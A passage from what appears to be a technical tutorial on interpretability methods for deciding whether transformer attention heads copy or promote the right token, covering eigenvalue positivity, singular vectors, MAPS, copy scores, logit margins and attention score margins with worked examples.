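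Elhage and colleagues point to Ginibre matrices, whose entries are independent Gaussian numbers, as a baseline. Their eigenvalues are positive and negative equally often, and many are complex. The OV tables of untrained models had a similar distribution. To estimate how far positivity typically differs from zero by chance, suppose the entries have variance 1. The eigenvalues of an n by n Ginibre matrix then spread roughly evenly over a disc of radius √n, so their absolute values sum to about (2/3)n√n. Their sum is the trace, which adds n independent entries and typically differs from zero by about √n. Positivity therefore typically differs from zero by about 1.5/n, or about 0.02 for a head with 64 dimensions.

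This estimate assumes that the embeddings don't favour any direction. If all token vectors share a large common component, one eigenvalue can outweigh the other 63, and positivity can be close to 1 or −1 by chance. A fairer baseline keeps the model's own W_E and W_U and randomises only W_OV.

In a one-layer model without MLPs, Elhage and colleagues found that 10 of the 12 heads were "significantly copying" by the eigenvalue measure. They reached a similar result by inspecting the largest table entries. They consider positive eigenvalues strong evidence of copying, because such values are improbable by default, but warn that these values don't prove that a matrix copies in every reasonable sense. Olsson and colleagues (2022) later reported that the eigenvalues correlate with copying in behavioural tests.

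Strongly negative values can reflect suppression, as in head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, whose OV table has a mostly negative diagonal. But Elhage and colleagues also saw heads with large negative eigenvalues in W_OV that attended mainly to the current token. They suggest these heads may delete old information from the residual stream to make room for new information.

### Positive eigenvalues without copying

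The warning about proof is easy to illustrate with two tokens, A and B:

| Logit | Attend to A | Attend to B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 |
| B | −2 | −1 |

The trace is 3 and the determinant is (4)(−1) − (3)(−2) = 2. The eigenvalues solve λ² − 3λ + 2 = 0, so they are 1 and 2, and positivity is 1. Yet the head promotes A no matter which token it attends to. Attending to B lowers B's logit by 1 and raises A's by 3.

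The two eigenvectors, (1, −1) for λ = 1 and (3, −2) for λ = 2, are only about 11 degrees apart, so representing B alone requires subtracting three copies of the first from one copy of the second. The table doubles the second and leaves the first unchanged, which gives (6, −4) − (3, −3) = (3, −1). B's diagonal entry is therefore negative even though both eigenvalues are positive. This can't happen in a symmetric table, because its eigenvectors are at right angles and its diagonal entries can't be negative when all its eigenvalues are positive. The other measures do better here, because only half the diagonal entries are positive and only one of the two tokens is the most raised in its own column.

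A different failure matters more for name movers: a head can score well without favoring the token it attends to over similar tokens. Suppose attending to any plural noun adds 1 to the logit of every plural noun and subtracts 1 from that of every singular noun, and attending to a singular noun does the reverse. The table's only nonzero eigenvalue is positive, so positivity is 1, and every diagonal entry is also positive. But attending to "cats" raises the logit of "dogs" exactly as much as that of "cats". Elhage and colleagues describe heads in slightly larger models that copy some mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which they consider a meaningful kind of copying. A head that raised all names equally would score just as well, but it wouldn't help in the indirect object task.

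Three of the four measures also change when a constant is added to a whole column of M, although this has no effect on the prediction because the final softmax cancels it. For example, subtracting 3 from every entry in the Mary and John part of the toy table, [2 0.5; 0.5 2], changes the eigenvalues from 2.5 and 1.5 to −3.5 and 1.5, lowers positivity from 1 to −0.4, and makes both diagonal entries negative. Subtracting each column's mean first removes this ambiguity.

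Layer normalisation, which rescales each column separately, can also change the sign of the trace. For example, diagonal entries of 3 and −2 sum to 1, but halving the first column changes the 3 to 1.5, and the sum becomes −0.5.

Only the top-k share is unaffected by both kinds of change, but it ignores margins. A token that leads the next-highest token by 0.01 counts as much as one that leads by 10. Its definition of a copy is also strict.

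The survey of six larger models by Elhelo and Geva gives an idea of how strict. Their copying score is a top-k share over about 440 common words, with k = 1 for most models and k = 3 for Llama-3.1. They calculated it separately for a list of 113 to 134 first names, and counted the heads that scored at least 15%:

| Model | Heads that copy common words | Heads that copy names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 35 | 71 |
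| Phi-2 | 15 | 25 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 11 | 27 |
| Pythia 12B | 9 | 23 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 2 | 3 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 1 | 14 |

GPT-2 XL has 1,200 heads, so about 3% of them copy common words by this standard. That is far below 10 out of 12, though both the models and the measures differ. In Llama-3.1 70B, the best head for common words copied 22% of them, while the best head for names copied 83%. A head that copies only names can therefore copy them very well and still have an unremarkable average over the whole vocabulary, because a hundred or so names hardly affect a sum of 50,000 diagonal entries.

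### ReDeEP's copying score

Researchers have used trace-based scores in applied work. In *ReDeEP*, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) studied why Llama-2-7B-chat sometimes contradicts a correct document during retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers questions using documents supplied in its prompt. They suspected that the model's copying heads were involved. To find those heads, they replaced eigenvalue positivity with a score made of two rankings.

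One ranking orders heads by the absolute value of the trace, from largest to smallest. The other uses the Gershgorin circle theorem, which guarantees that every eigenvalue lies in at least one of N discs in the complex plane. Disc i is centred on M_ii, and its radius is the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in row i. Sun and colleagues collect the boundary points of these discs, count the statistical outliers, and rank heads with fewer outliers higher. The copying score is the sum of the two ranks.

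A matrix can have a positive trace even when most of its eigenvalues are negative. For example, the eigenvalues 5, −1, −1 and −1 sum to 2. So their justification for using the trace, that a positive trace suggests more positive than negative eigenvalues, doesn't hold. The trace also depends on the overall size of the weights, which positivity divides out. Taking the absolute value is worse, because a head that strongly suppresses every token it attends to then gets the same rank as one that strongly copies them.

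The discs can't correct for this. Llama-2's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so each radius is a sum of 31,999 absolute values. Even if the typical off-diagonal entry were a hundredth the size of the diagonal entry, the radius would be about 320 times the distance from the disc's centre to zero. Such a disc covers positive and negative numbers almost equally. Counting outliers among the boundary points measures how uneven the rows are, and gives little information about the signs of the eigenvalues.

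Calculating the eigenvalues exactly takes little computation, although they were avoided on the grounds that it would take too much. Llama-2-7B's heads have 128 dimensions, so reversing the order of the factors, as for GPT-2, reduces the problem to a 128 by 128 matrix. The disc radii require all of the table's roughly one billion entries, because the absolute value of each entry can be taken only after the factors are multiplied.

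The score does pick out heads that matter for the task. Across the model's 1,024 heads, it correlated at 0.41 with how much more a head's attended text resembled the answer in truthful responses than in hallucinated ones. It correlated at 0.46 with how closely that resemblance tracked truthfulness from response to response. Adding noise to the attention scores of the selected heads also hurt the model's predictions of truthful answers more than adding noise to those of other heads. These results support a link between the selected heads and the use of documents, but they don't establish whether the heads copy, because a ranking by absolute trace would also select strong suppressors.

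### Eigenvalues in two-head models

In very small models, researchers can compare eigenvalue readings with a fairly complete account of what each head does. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained models from scratch on a symbolic version of the indirect object task, with six names, two special tokens and only 60 possible sequences. A model with one layer, two heads of four dimensions each and no MLPs solved it perfectly. Its eigenvalue positivity was:

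| Head | OV | QK |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | −0.06 |
| 1 | 0.55 | −0.65 |

Head 0 attends about equally to the two names in the first clause and raises the logits of both. Head 1 attends mainly to the repeated subject and to the other name in the first clause. Its output points roughly along the right name's vector minus the wrong name's, so adding the two heads' outputs largely cancels the wrong name.

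An OV positivity of 1 fits head 0's role. Head 1 mainly separates the right name from the wrong one in this task, although its positivity of 0.55 would suggest a moderate copier. Two of its eigenvalues are positive, and the other two are a complex pair with negative real parts. Adhikari interprets that pair as subtracting from the other name's logit, but this relies on the measured direction of the head's output, since the eigenvalues alone don't show which names' logits the head raises or lowers. Chance is also a bigger concern with so few dimensions. For random heads of this size, positivity typically differs from zero by about 0.4, so neither 0.55 nor −0.65 is very unusual.

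Head 0's QK reading of −0.06 is hard to interpret, because a value near zero can mean that the matrix has no structure, that its eigenvalues mostly represent rotations, or that strong positive and negative parts cancel. There was some cancellation here, since one eigenvalue was about −5.2 and a complex pair with positive real parts nearly balanced it. The head could also be choosing sources by position, in which case the token part of the score would hardly matter. To check, Adhikari replaced every name's embedding with the average of all six, so that only position distinguished the names. Head 0 still attended almost equally to the two names in the first clause, so its attention is mostly positional.

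Constants also affect QK readings, because adding a constant to a row of the QK table changes the table's eigenvalues but not the attention weights. So a negative QK positivity is weak evidence that a head avoids matching tokens, unless someone has first subtracted each row's mean.

### Reading singular vectors

Many useful heads don't copy at all. Suppose that attending to "France" adds 1 to the logit of "Paris", attending to "Japan" adds 1 to the logit of "Tokyo", and every other entry in the table is zero. The diagonal and the trace are both zero. Applying the table twice also gives zero, because the head does nothing when it attends to a capital. Every eigenvalue is therefore zero, and positivity is 0/0. No measure of copying can detect this head, even though it maps countries to capitals perfectly.

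Singular value decomposition (SVD) can detect it. Any OV matrix can be written as

W_OV = Σ_k σ_k u_k v_k^T

where the u_k are unit vectors at right angles to one another, as are the v_k, and the singular values σ_k are positive. Applied to a source vector x, the matrix measures how much of x lies along v_k, multiplies the result by σ_k, and writes that amount of u_k. To put this into words, a researcher multiplies u_k by the unembedding and lists the tokens with the largest entries in W_U u_k. Comparing v_k with the token embeddings gives a matching list for the source side.

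Papers differ on whether the left or the right singular vectors are the directions a head reads, so a list of tokens is ambiguous unless the reader knows the convention. With column vectors, as here, a head reads along the right singular vectors and writes along the left ones. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026), which applies the method to the image-and-text model CLIP, uses the reverse. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) writes the product as W_O W_V = USV and turns the rows of V into tokens to study heads in GPT-2 and Pythia 6.9B that support factual answers. With column vectors, those rows would describe what a head reads.

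W_OV and −W_OV have the same singular values, so these can't be used to tell copying from suppression. The difference lies in how u_k and v_k line up. Each direction adds σ_k v_k^T W_E W_U u_k to the trace of the OV table, and the sign of this term shows whether the direction copies or suppresses. Flipping the signs of both u_k and v_k leaves their product unchanged, so the top and bottom of each token list are equally important.

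A more serious limitation is that a singular vector can reveal a topic without showing which input token leads to which output token. In the France and Japan example, both singular values are 1, so the decomposition can pair "France" with "Paris" and "Japan" with "Tokyo", or it can pair "France plus Japan" with "Paris plus Tokyo" and "France minus Japan" with "Paris minus Tokyo". In the second case, a list with Paris and Tokyo at the top would correctly suggest capitals but wouldn't show which country leads to which. Millidge and Black (2022) had a language model interpret the token lists of singular vectors, and Elhelo and Geva similarly object that these lists leave out the mapping from input to output.

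*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) projects the unembedding vectors onto the whole subspace associated with a head and uses the projections to find representative tokens. Because it uses the whole subspace rather than individual directions, the result doesn't depend on the choice of axes inside the subspace. But the result is still a set of tokens, which alone can't show which source produces which output.

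Running the model can show which directions it uses. In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) gave each singular direction an adjustable weight between 0 and 1, and trained the weights to reproduce the original model's predictions on a task while keeping as few directions as possible. In the indirect object task, only a small subset of the directions inside the name movers contributed meaningfully, and different directions served different subfunctions. In a pronoun task, certain directions consistently affected "he" and "she", and scaling them changed the model's prediction.

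Ahmad and colleagues' training objective rewards small sets of directions, so finding a small set is partly a result of the method. The stronger evidence is that so few directions can closely reproduce the model's behaviour. They also found some directions hard to interpret. If a name mover contains several subfunctions, a single copying score averages over them, including any that the task doesn't use.

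### Scoring a known relation

The relation search by Elhelo and Geva, which they call MAPS, keeps the source and target together. For a relation R with a list D_R of token pairs (s, t), its score is

φ_R(M) = (number of pairs for which t is among the k largest entries in column s) / |D_R|

For pairs such as (Mary, Mary), the score is the top-k share of the diagonal. Replacing M with −M gives a score for suppression. For relations other than copying, k is 10 in most models and 25 in Llama-3.1, whose vocabulary is much larger and often has several tokens for the same word.

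The best country-to-capital head in Pythia 12B scored 0.97, or 31 of the 32 countries, and 31 heads in that model passed the 15% threshold for this relation. To check whether similar token embeddings could produce such scores on their own, Elhelo and Geva replaced the OV matrices with random ones that had the same mean and standard deviation as those in each layer. In GPT-2 XL, 5 random matrices passed for at least one relation, compared with 250 trained heads. No random matrices passed in the other five models.

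They also tested whether the model needs the heads that MAPS finds. They set the outputs of the highest-scoring heads to zero at the last position, removing up to 150 heads in Pythia 12B, and compared this with removing equal numbers of random heads. The accuracy of Pythia 12B on prompts that require each relation was:

| Relation | Original model | Without the relation's heads | Without random heads |
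|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 |
| Name copying | 1.00 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Adjective to comparative | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.82 |
| Word to first letter | 0.91 | 0.34 | 0.87 |
| Copying common words | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 |

Removing the country-to-capital heads left accuracy on unrelated tasks almost unchanged (0.89 before and 0.90 after), so those heads seem fairly specific. The comparative heads were less specific, since removing them lowered accuracy on other tasks from 0.92 to 0.63. In the Llama-3.1 models the drops were often smaller, but for 9 of 11 relations they were still larger than in the random and unrelated-task comparisons.

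The method also seems to work for source words that the tokeniser splits into several pieces. Elhelo and Geva collected such words for 11 relations. In 53 of 64 combinations of model and relation, the correlation between the table's score and the running head's outputs was no more than 0.05 lower than for single tokens.

MAPS can find only the relations someone thinks to test. In GPT-2 small, it correctly classified the known name movers and the heads that suppress names, and found 25 heads with similar operations that earlier work had not reported. Every known head also had additional functions. Depending on the model, between 11% and 38% of the classified heads implemented relations from more than one of the four categories (algorithmic, factual, linguistic and translation).

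Several heads can also share a single function. In the four-layer model that Bushnaq and colleagues analysed, heads that attend to the previous token read from and write to largely separate subspaces, so together they can carry more information than any one head could. If several heads have the same attention weights, their OV tables add up, and the sum describes their joint effect better than any single head's score. Traces also add up, but positivity and top-k shares have to be recalculated from the combined table.

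The main weakness of the MAPS score is that it doesn't check whether the output depends on the source. In Pythia 12B, a head that raised the same 10 capitals for every country would score 10 out of 32, or 31%, and pass the 15% threshold. The best head scored 97%, which is too high for a fixed set of 10 capitals. In Llama-3.1, where k is 25 and the list has 45 countries, a fixed set of 25 capitals would score 56%. The best country-to-capital head in the 8-billion-parameter version scored 49%, so we can't tell from that score alone whether attending to "France" raises "Paris" any more than "Berlin".

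## Testing whether a head promotes the right token over its rivals

The logit margin directly compares the right name with its rival, which the copy score, the best-known test of name mover heads, doesn't do. Computing the margin takes only one more subtraction.

### The copy score

Wang and colleagues wanted to check that heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 copy names in general. Their procedure for each name in a sample of prompts was:

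1. Run the model and take the residual stream vector at the name's position, just after the first MLP layer.
2. Multiply it by the head's W_OV. The result is what the head would write if it put all its attention on that name.
3. Apply the final layer normalisation and the unembedding to get a logit for every token.
4. Count a success if the name is among the five highest logits.

The copy score is the share of successes. Over 1,000 samples, all three name movers scored above 95%, while the average head scored below 20%.

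Heads 10.7 and 11.10, which lower the logit of the name they attend to, need a different version of the test. A low copy score could mean that a head suppresses names or that it has no effect on them. So Wang and colleagues reversed the sign of W_OV, which moves the most suppressed tokens to the top of the list, and repeated the procedure. The resulting negative copy score was 98% for the two heads and 12% for an average head.

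A head that ranked tokens at random would score about 0.01%, because only five of the 50,257 tokens can pass. This baseline is too easy to beat, because GPT-2's tied embeddings may make a name's input and output vectors similar without any specialised copying. The average over the model's own heads is a fairer comparison, although it doesn't show how many other heads score highly. Wang and colleagues found at least four more heads (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) that closely resemble name movers in what they attend to and write, but matter less for the task.

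The score also covers a narrow set of inputs. The names are all single-token English first names, and step 1 leaves out what the layers between the first MLP and the head add to the vector. A score above 95% is good evidence that a head copies common first names, but weaker evidence that it copies other words.

### What a top-5 test misses

Consider five invented heads, each with all its attention on "Mary":

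| Head | Added to "Mary" | Added to "John" | Tokens raised more than "Mary" | In the top 5? | Lead over "John" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 0 | yes | 0 |
| B | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | yes | 1.5 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0 | yes | 0.015 |
| D | 2 | 0.5 | 6 | no | 1.5 |
| E | −1 | −3 | thousands | no | 2 |

Head A adds 2 to the logit of every name in a fixed set, whichever of those names it attends to. It passes the test for "Mary" but can't help the model choose between Mary and John, because it raises both equally. If the set contained a hundred names and the head raised them all by exactly 2, only five could be in the top five, so its copy score would be low. But adding an extra 0.01 to the attended name's logit would raise the copy score to 100%, even with a cutoff of one instead of five.

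Head C has the same preferences as B at a hundredth of the size. Ranks don't depend on size, and step 3 of the procedure rescales the head's output to a standard length, so B and C get the same copy score. This matters when researchers track scores over time. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed several kinds of head through the training of the Pythia models in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. Their measure of successor heads, which promote the next item in a sequence, eventually fell while performance on the related task held steady. They suggest that fewer heads may have been doing the task with a larger effect on the logits, which a score based on ranks can't confirm.

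Head D fails because six other tokens, perhaps "Maria" and variant spellings of "Mary", rank above "Mary". None of them matters in a sentence about Mary and John, where D is as useful as B. Raising the cutoff to 10 would let D pass, but it would also admit more heads that raise a whole class of words. Head E fails at any reasonable cutoff because it lowers both names, yet it separates them better than any of the other heads.

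### The logit margin

Let W_U[t] be the row of the unembedding matrix for token t, written as a vector. With full attention on a source vector x, the head adds W_U[t]^T W_OV x to the logit of t. Subtracting the rival's value from the right token's gives the logit margin:

m = (W_U[right] − W_U[rival])^T W_OV x

Only this difference affects the choice between the two tokens. The softmax divides every exponentiated logit by the same sum, which cancels in the ratio of two probabilities. With ℓ for a token's logit:

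P(right) / P(rival) = exp(ℓ_right − ℓ_rival)

A head that adds 1.5 more to the right token than to its rival multiplies this ratio by exp(1.5), or about 4.5.

The final layer normalisation changes the margin's size but can't change its sign. A researcher therefore has to divide a raw margin by the standard deviation of the final residual stream before comparing it with the model's average lead of 3.56 for the right name.

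A single positive margin can still mislead. Suppose a head adds 3 to "Mary" and 1 to "John" no matter what it reads. Its margin is 2 when Mary is the right answer and −2 when John is, so it has a fixed preference for one name and copies nothing. Computing the margin in both directions exposes this. The average of the two is

½ (W_U[Mary] − W_U[John])^T W_OV (x_Mary − x_John)

which is zero for the head with the fixed preference and 1.5 for the toy head with Mary, John and store. Adding a constant to a whole row or column of the OV table doesn't change this average, so it avoids a weakness of the trace and of eigenvalue positivity.

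The average shouldn't replace the two separate margins, though. In the two-token table with positive eigenvalues, the attended token's margin over the other is 6 for A and −4 for B. The average is 1, which is positive because attending to B reduces A's lead from 6 to 4, but the head would still push the model towards A whichever token it attended to.

For a list of 100 names, every margin comes from a 100 by 100 block of the OV table, which gives 9,900 ordered pairs of a right name and a rival. A researcher can report the share of pairs with a positive margin, the median margin, and the lowest margins, which show whether the head fails for particular names.

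### Choosing rivals and baselines

The choice of rival depends on the claim being tested. For indirect object identification, the rival is the other name in the prompt, because the model would predict that name if it confused the two roles. Comparing the right token with an unrelated token of similar frequency helps rule out a general preference for common words. Comparing it with a near-synonym or another word from the same category shows whether the head promotes that specific token or any word on the same topic.

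Some tasks have several right or wrong answers. Tigges and colleagues prefer logit differences when patching models because these may be better at detecting components that work against the right answer. However, they note that the measure fits only one right and one wrong token. For a task that asks for any year later than 1732, they instead subtracted the total probability of the invalid years from that of the valid ones. For a single head, averaging the rivals' unembedding rows keeps the margin linear, but the average can hide a strong rival. The smallest margin over all rivals is stricter, since it is positive only if the right token beats every one.

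Leaving out the rival brings back the problem with head A. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) computes an "OV copy score" as W_U[target]^T W_OV W_E[source], averaged over 200 random token pairs. The score keeps the size of the effect, which the top-5 test discards, but a head that raises all logits equally would also score well.

Two baselines help show whether a margin is large. The first is the same margin for every other head in the model, since a value of 1.5 means little if half the heads reach it. The second keeps the right token and its rival but shuffles the source tokens, for example by measuring how much the head promotes "Mary" over "John" when the source token is "Anna". If the shuffled margins are as large as the real ones, the margin doesn't depend on the source token.

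### Weighting each source by its attention

All these margins assume full attention on one source. In a real text the head divides its attention, and because its output is a weighted sum, the margins add up in the same way. The head's contribution to the right token's lead at destination i is

Σ_j A_ij m_j

where m_j is the margin for source j. Researchers call this kind of accounting direct logit attribution. Splitting it by source shows which words in the text produced the effect. Only the final normalisation's divisor and a constant from the biases are missing from the sum.

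The toy head's margins for Mary over John are 1.5 at Mary, −1.5 at John and 0 at "store". With attention weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the contribution is

0.6 × 1.5 − 0.2 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.6

which would multiply the odds of Mary over John by about 1.8.

A suppressing head can make the same contribution by attending to the wrong name. If the toy head's margins had the opposite signs, weights of 0.1 on Mary and 0.5 on John would give −0.15 + 0.75 = 0.6. Tigges and colleagues found that copy suppression heads help in this way in the Pythia models, because they suppress the name that appears more often, which is the wrong answer. In GPT-2 small's circuit, copy suppression heads work against the right answer. So the sign of a head's copy score isn't enough to tell whether the head helps with a task.

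Wang and colleagues also checked the name movers in the running model. On average, these heads put 0.59 of their attention on the indirect object. For 500 samples, the researchers plotted the attention each name received against the projection of the head's output along that name's unembedding vector, counting both occurrences of the subject together. The correlation was above 0.81. They left out the final layer normalisation and report similar results when they tried to approximate it.

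Some of this correlation follows from the arithmetic, because the attention weight is a factor in the output. The result also shows that the amount written per unit of attention is positive and fairly steady across names. This is some evidence against a head of type A, which would raise "Mary" just as much by attending to John. If such a head's total attention to the two names stayed about constant, the correlation would be close to zero. But the plot measures each name's logit separately, and a margin would test the choice between them more directly. Wang and colleagues used the difference between the two names' unembedding vectors when they examined the backup heads.

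How a head comes to put 0.6 on Mary and only 0.2 on John is a question for its QK path.

### Successor heads

The same approach works when the right token differs from the source. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) studied heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" or "first" into "second". They listed tokens from eight kinds of sequence, including numerals up to 200, days, months and letters, and computed each token's column of the OV table using the first MLP's output as the input vector. A head succeeds on "Monday" if it raises "Tuesday" more than any other day, and it counts as a successor head if it succeeds on more than half of the tokens. They found successor heads in models from 31 million to 12 billion parameters, including versions of Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama-2.

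The test's difficulty depends on the sequence. A random head would succeed on a day about one time in seven and on a numeral about one time in 200. Numerals also make up about two-thirds of the listed tokens (before counting variants with and without a leading space), so a head that increments only numerals could qualify. Gould and colleagues avoid this problem for the best heads of three models by reporting a separate score for each sequence.

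In the best successor head of Pythia-1.4B, much of the effect comes from input features that encode a number's last digit. When applied to such a feature alone, the head gave high logits to numbers whose last digit was one higher. So when the input is "13", the rivals "24" and "34" are harder for "14" to beat than an arbitrary number would be.

Lan, Torr and Barez (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, measured succession differently, keeping the top-5 test and the full vocabulary. They counted a success when the next item in the sequence had one of the five highest logits. Head 9.1 in GPT-2 small scored 87.37% on numerals from 1 to 97, compared with 3.29% for an average head. On number words, head 9.1 scored 90.63% and an average head 2.97%.

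The same head had a copy score of 59% on numerals. The two scores add up to more than 100%, so for at least 46% of the numerals both the number and its successor were in the top five. Neither score shows which token the head promotes more, but the margin between the two tokens would.

Lan and colleagues also list the head's top three output tokens for a few inputs:

| Token read by head 9.1 | Top three output tokens |
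|---|---|
| 78 | 79, 80, 81 |
| six | seventh, eighth, seven |
| August | ighth, eighth, ninth |

For "six", the word "seven" scores higher than every other number word, so the head would pass the test Gould and colleagues use. It also passes the top-5 test. But if the top-5 list is in descending order, "seventh" scores higher than "seven", so the margin would be negative with "seventh" as the rival. These results are consistent because the head seems to encode position in a sequence better than the form of the number the text needs.

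Month sequences show a limit of reading logits straight from the OV table. Head 9.1 never promotes the next month, but 31.25% of the time it promotes the next rank, such as "third" after "February". No other head in the model does this. Yet removing head 9.1 from the circuit lowered performance on month sequences by 43%, more than on numerals (35%) or number words (28%). On most samples, the right answer didn't appear among the model's predictions until the MLP in the same layer, which runs after the head. Perhaps the head supplies the rank and the MLP turns it into a month, though the scores alone aren't enough to establish this.

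In Llama-2-7B, head 20.17 had a successor score of only 33.3%, but the average was 0.46%, and removing the head lowered performance on numerals by 57%. It is therefore more informative here to compare a head's score with those of other heads in the same model than with a fixed threshold.

Attention patterns are a poor substitute for these tests. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) searched three models for successor heads by looking for strong attention to the current item, the pattern reported in earlier work. The top candidates in OLMo 1B and OLMoE put at least 78% of their attention there. Pythia 1B's top candidate put 91% on the previous token and 7% on the current one, yet the model continued sequences about as accurately as the other two.

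### Answers that are not copies

Sometimes the right token is different from the one a head reads. If a document mentions that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum and the question is who has been to Helsinki, a head may have to read "Kiasma" and write "Yuki". Earlier methods for finding retrieval heads, which fetch information from a long prompt, would miss such a head. Wu and colleagues' 2025 score credits a head when the token it attends to most is in the relevant passage and is the same token the model generates. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) applied this score to questions that can't be answered by copying, and the top head's value fell from 0.97 to 0.03.

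Their alternative, LOCOS, uses direct logit attribution by source. When the model generates the answer token y, source j contributes

φ_j = A_j W_U[y]^T W_O v_j

where A_j is the attention weight and v_j the value vector. The score adds up φ_j over the n tokens of the relevant passage (the "needle") and subtracts what n average tokens from the rest of the prompt contribute:

Σ_needle φ_j − n/(N − n) × Σ_rest φ_j

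where N is the number of tokens available. Gema and colleagues average this over all answer tokens in the prompts that the model answers correctly. If a head wrote equally strongly towards the answer from every source, the score would reduce to a comparison of attention weights. It adds information to the extent that the OV output differs between sources.

They illustrate the calculation with made-up numbers. The needle has 12 tokens in a prompt of 3,000. The head puts only 0.08 of its attention on "Kiasma", but this adds 1.3 to the logit of "Yuki". The needle as a whole adds 4.7. The other 2,988 tokens add 58.3, which averages 0.23 per 12 tokens. The head's score is the difference between 4.7 and 0.23, about 4.5, which is high.

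In this example, more than 90% of the head's push towards "Yuki" comes from outside the needle. A positive score means that the needle contributes more per token than the rest of the prompt, but it may still contribute little overall. The score also compares sources without comparing "Yuki" to a rival token, so a head that raised every person's name after reading "Kiasma" would score as well as one that raised only "Yuki". Replacing W_U[y] with W_U[y] − W_U[rival], where the rival is another character's name, would test whether the head promotes "Yuki" over that name.

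Gema and colleagues tested the heads they selected by ablation in six models: Qwen3 with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, Gemma-3 with 12 and 27 billion, and OLMo-3.1 with 32 billion. They measured answers on NoLiMa, a benchmark of non-literal questions about long texts, with ROUGE-L, which runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how much of the reference answer the model reproduces. Ablating 50 heads in Qwen3-8B gave these results on 800 new prompts:

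| How they chose the 50 heads | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| No ablation | 0.401 |
| LOCOS | 0.000 |
| The same contrast, using attention weights only | 0.148 |
| Token matching on literal questions | 0.292 |
| Token matching on NoLiMa | 0.337 |

Ablating randomly chosen heads left the score between 0.358 and 0.402. Much of the improvement over token matching came from the new comparison between needle and rest, since ablating heads chosen by attention weights alone already lowered the score to 0.148. Including the OV output lowered it further in this model and made a larger difference in Qwen3-32B (0.077 with it, 0.346 without), but made little difference in Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3.1. In Gemma-3-27B, choosing heads by attention weights alone worked better. Ablating 20 heads chosen this way lowered ROUGE-L to 0.118, compared with 0.369 for LOCOS.

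Choosing heads that raise the answer's logit and then finding that the answer suffers without them risks circularity. As a control, Gema and colleagues ablated the heads with the most negative scores, whose push towards the answer comes mainly from text outside the needle, and ROUGE-L stayed near its original level. This control is useful, but the scores have a much longer positive tail than negative tail, so the two groups of heads may not have been equally strong. Ablating the LOCOS heads also left accuracy on factual recall and arithmetic near its original level, so these heads don't seem to be important for every task.

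Gema and colleagues ablated each head by replacing its query with a fixed average, leaving its value and output weights unchanged. The head could still promote the answer, but it could no longer select what to attend to based on the question. The ablation therefore shows that the model depends on these heads attending selectively, but gives only indirect evidence about their OV paths.

Results were mixed on two other long-text benchmarks. In Qwen3-8B, accuracy fell from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs, and from 0.62 to 0.20 on BABILong, which involves tracking objects through a story. LOCOS chose the most damaging heads in six of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. On MuSiQue, the heads chosen by literal token matching mattered more in both Gemma-3 models and in OLMo-3.1.

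LOCOS also does not account for what later layers do with a head's output. Gema and colleagues compared it with activation patching, in which they patched one head at a time and measured the answer's lead over its strongest rival. The two methods' top-ten lists shared only two heads in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B. Some disagreement is expected, because patching one head at a time can miss heads that compensate for each other, and only the patching measure included a rival. Gema and colleagues recommend treating the selected heads as important collectively, without assuming that each one is important by itself.

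## Testing whether a head attends to the right source

The name movers copy whichever name they attend to, so they help with the task only if they attend to Mary more than to John. We can test this by comparing attention scores, and the softmax determines which comparisons are meaningful.

### Which scores can be compared

For each destination, the softmax turns the scores of all allowed sources into weights. Suppose the scores of Mary, John and "store", after division by √d_head, are 2.1, 1.0 and 1.0. Their exponentials are 8.17, 2.72 and 2.72, so the weights are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. If we add 5 to every score, every exponential grows by the same factor of about 148, so the weights don't change.

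Any part of the score that is equal for all sources therefore has no effect. In GPT-2 this includes everything that the key bias contributes. (In a rotary model the key bias does matter, because its contribution varies with distance.)

We also can't tell from a single score how much attention a source gets. If the three scores from some other destination were all 6, each source would get only a third of the attention, even though 6 is higher than 2.1. We can't compare scores from different destinations because they pass through different softmaxes.

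We can compare two sources for the same destination. With q for the query at the destination and k for a key, the score margin of the right source over an alternative is

s = q · (k_right − k_alternative) / √d_head

and the ratio of the two attention weights is exp(s). A margin of 1.1 gives the right source three times the weight of the alternative, whatever else the text contains. Some researchers report scores before the division. In GPT-2 small, where √d_head is 8, the same margin would then be 8.8.

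The right source's share of attention also depends on how many alternatives there are. Its weight is

A_right = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−s_a))

where the sum runs over all the alternatives a. With a margin of 1.1 over each of two alternatives, the weight is 0.6. With the same margin over each of ten alternatives, it is only about 0.23. To keep a weight of 0.6, the head would need a margin of 2.7 over ten equal alternatives and 7.3 over a thousand. A head that finds the right name in a short sentence can therefore miss it in a long document, even if its margin over each word is the same.

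### Margin, rank and weight

To run the test, a researcher fixes the destination, names the right source and its alternatives before looking at the attention pattern, and computes three numbers over a set of prompts. They are the score margin over each alternative, the share of prompts in which the right source scores highest (the rank-1 rate), and the attention weight on the right source. Each number can mislead without the other two, as three invented heads show. Each reads a text with two names, a first token and ten other tokens, and the table gives their scores after division by √d_head:

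| Head | Right name | Rival name | First token | Each other token | Margin over rival | Weight on right name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| C | 4 | 1 | 7 | 0 | 3 | 0.05 |

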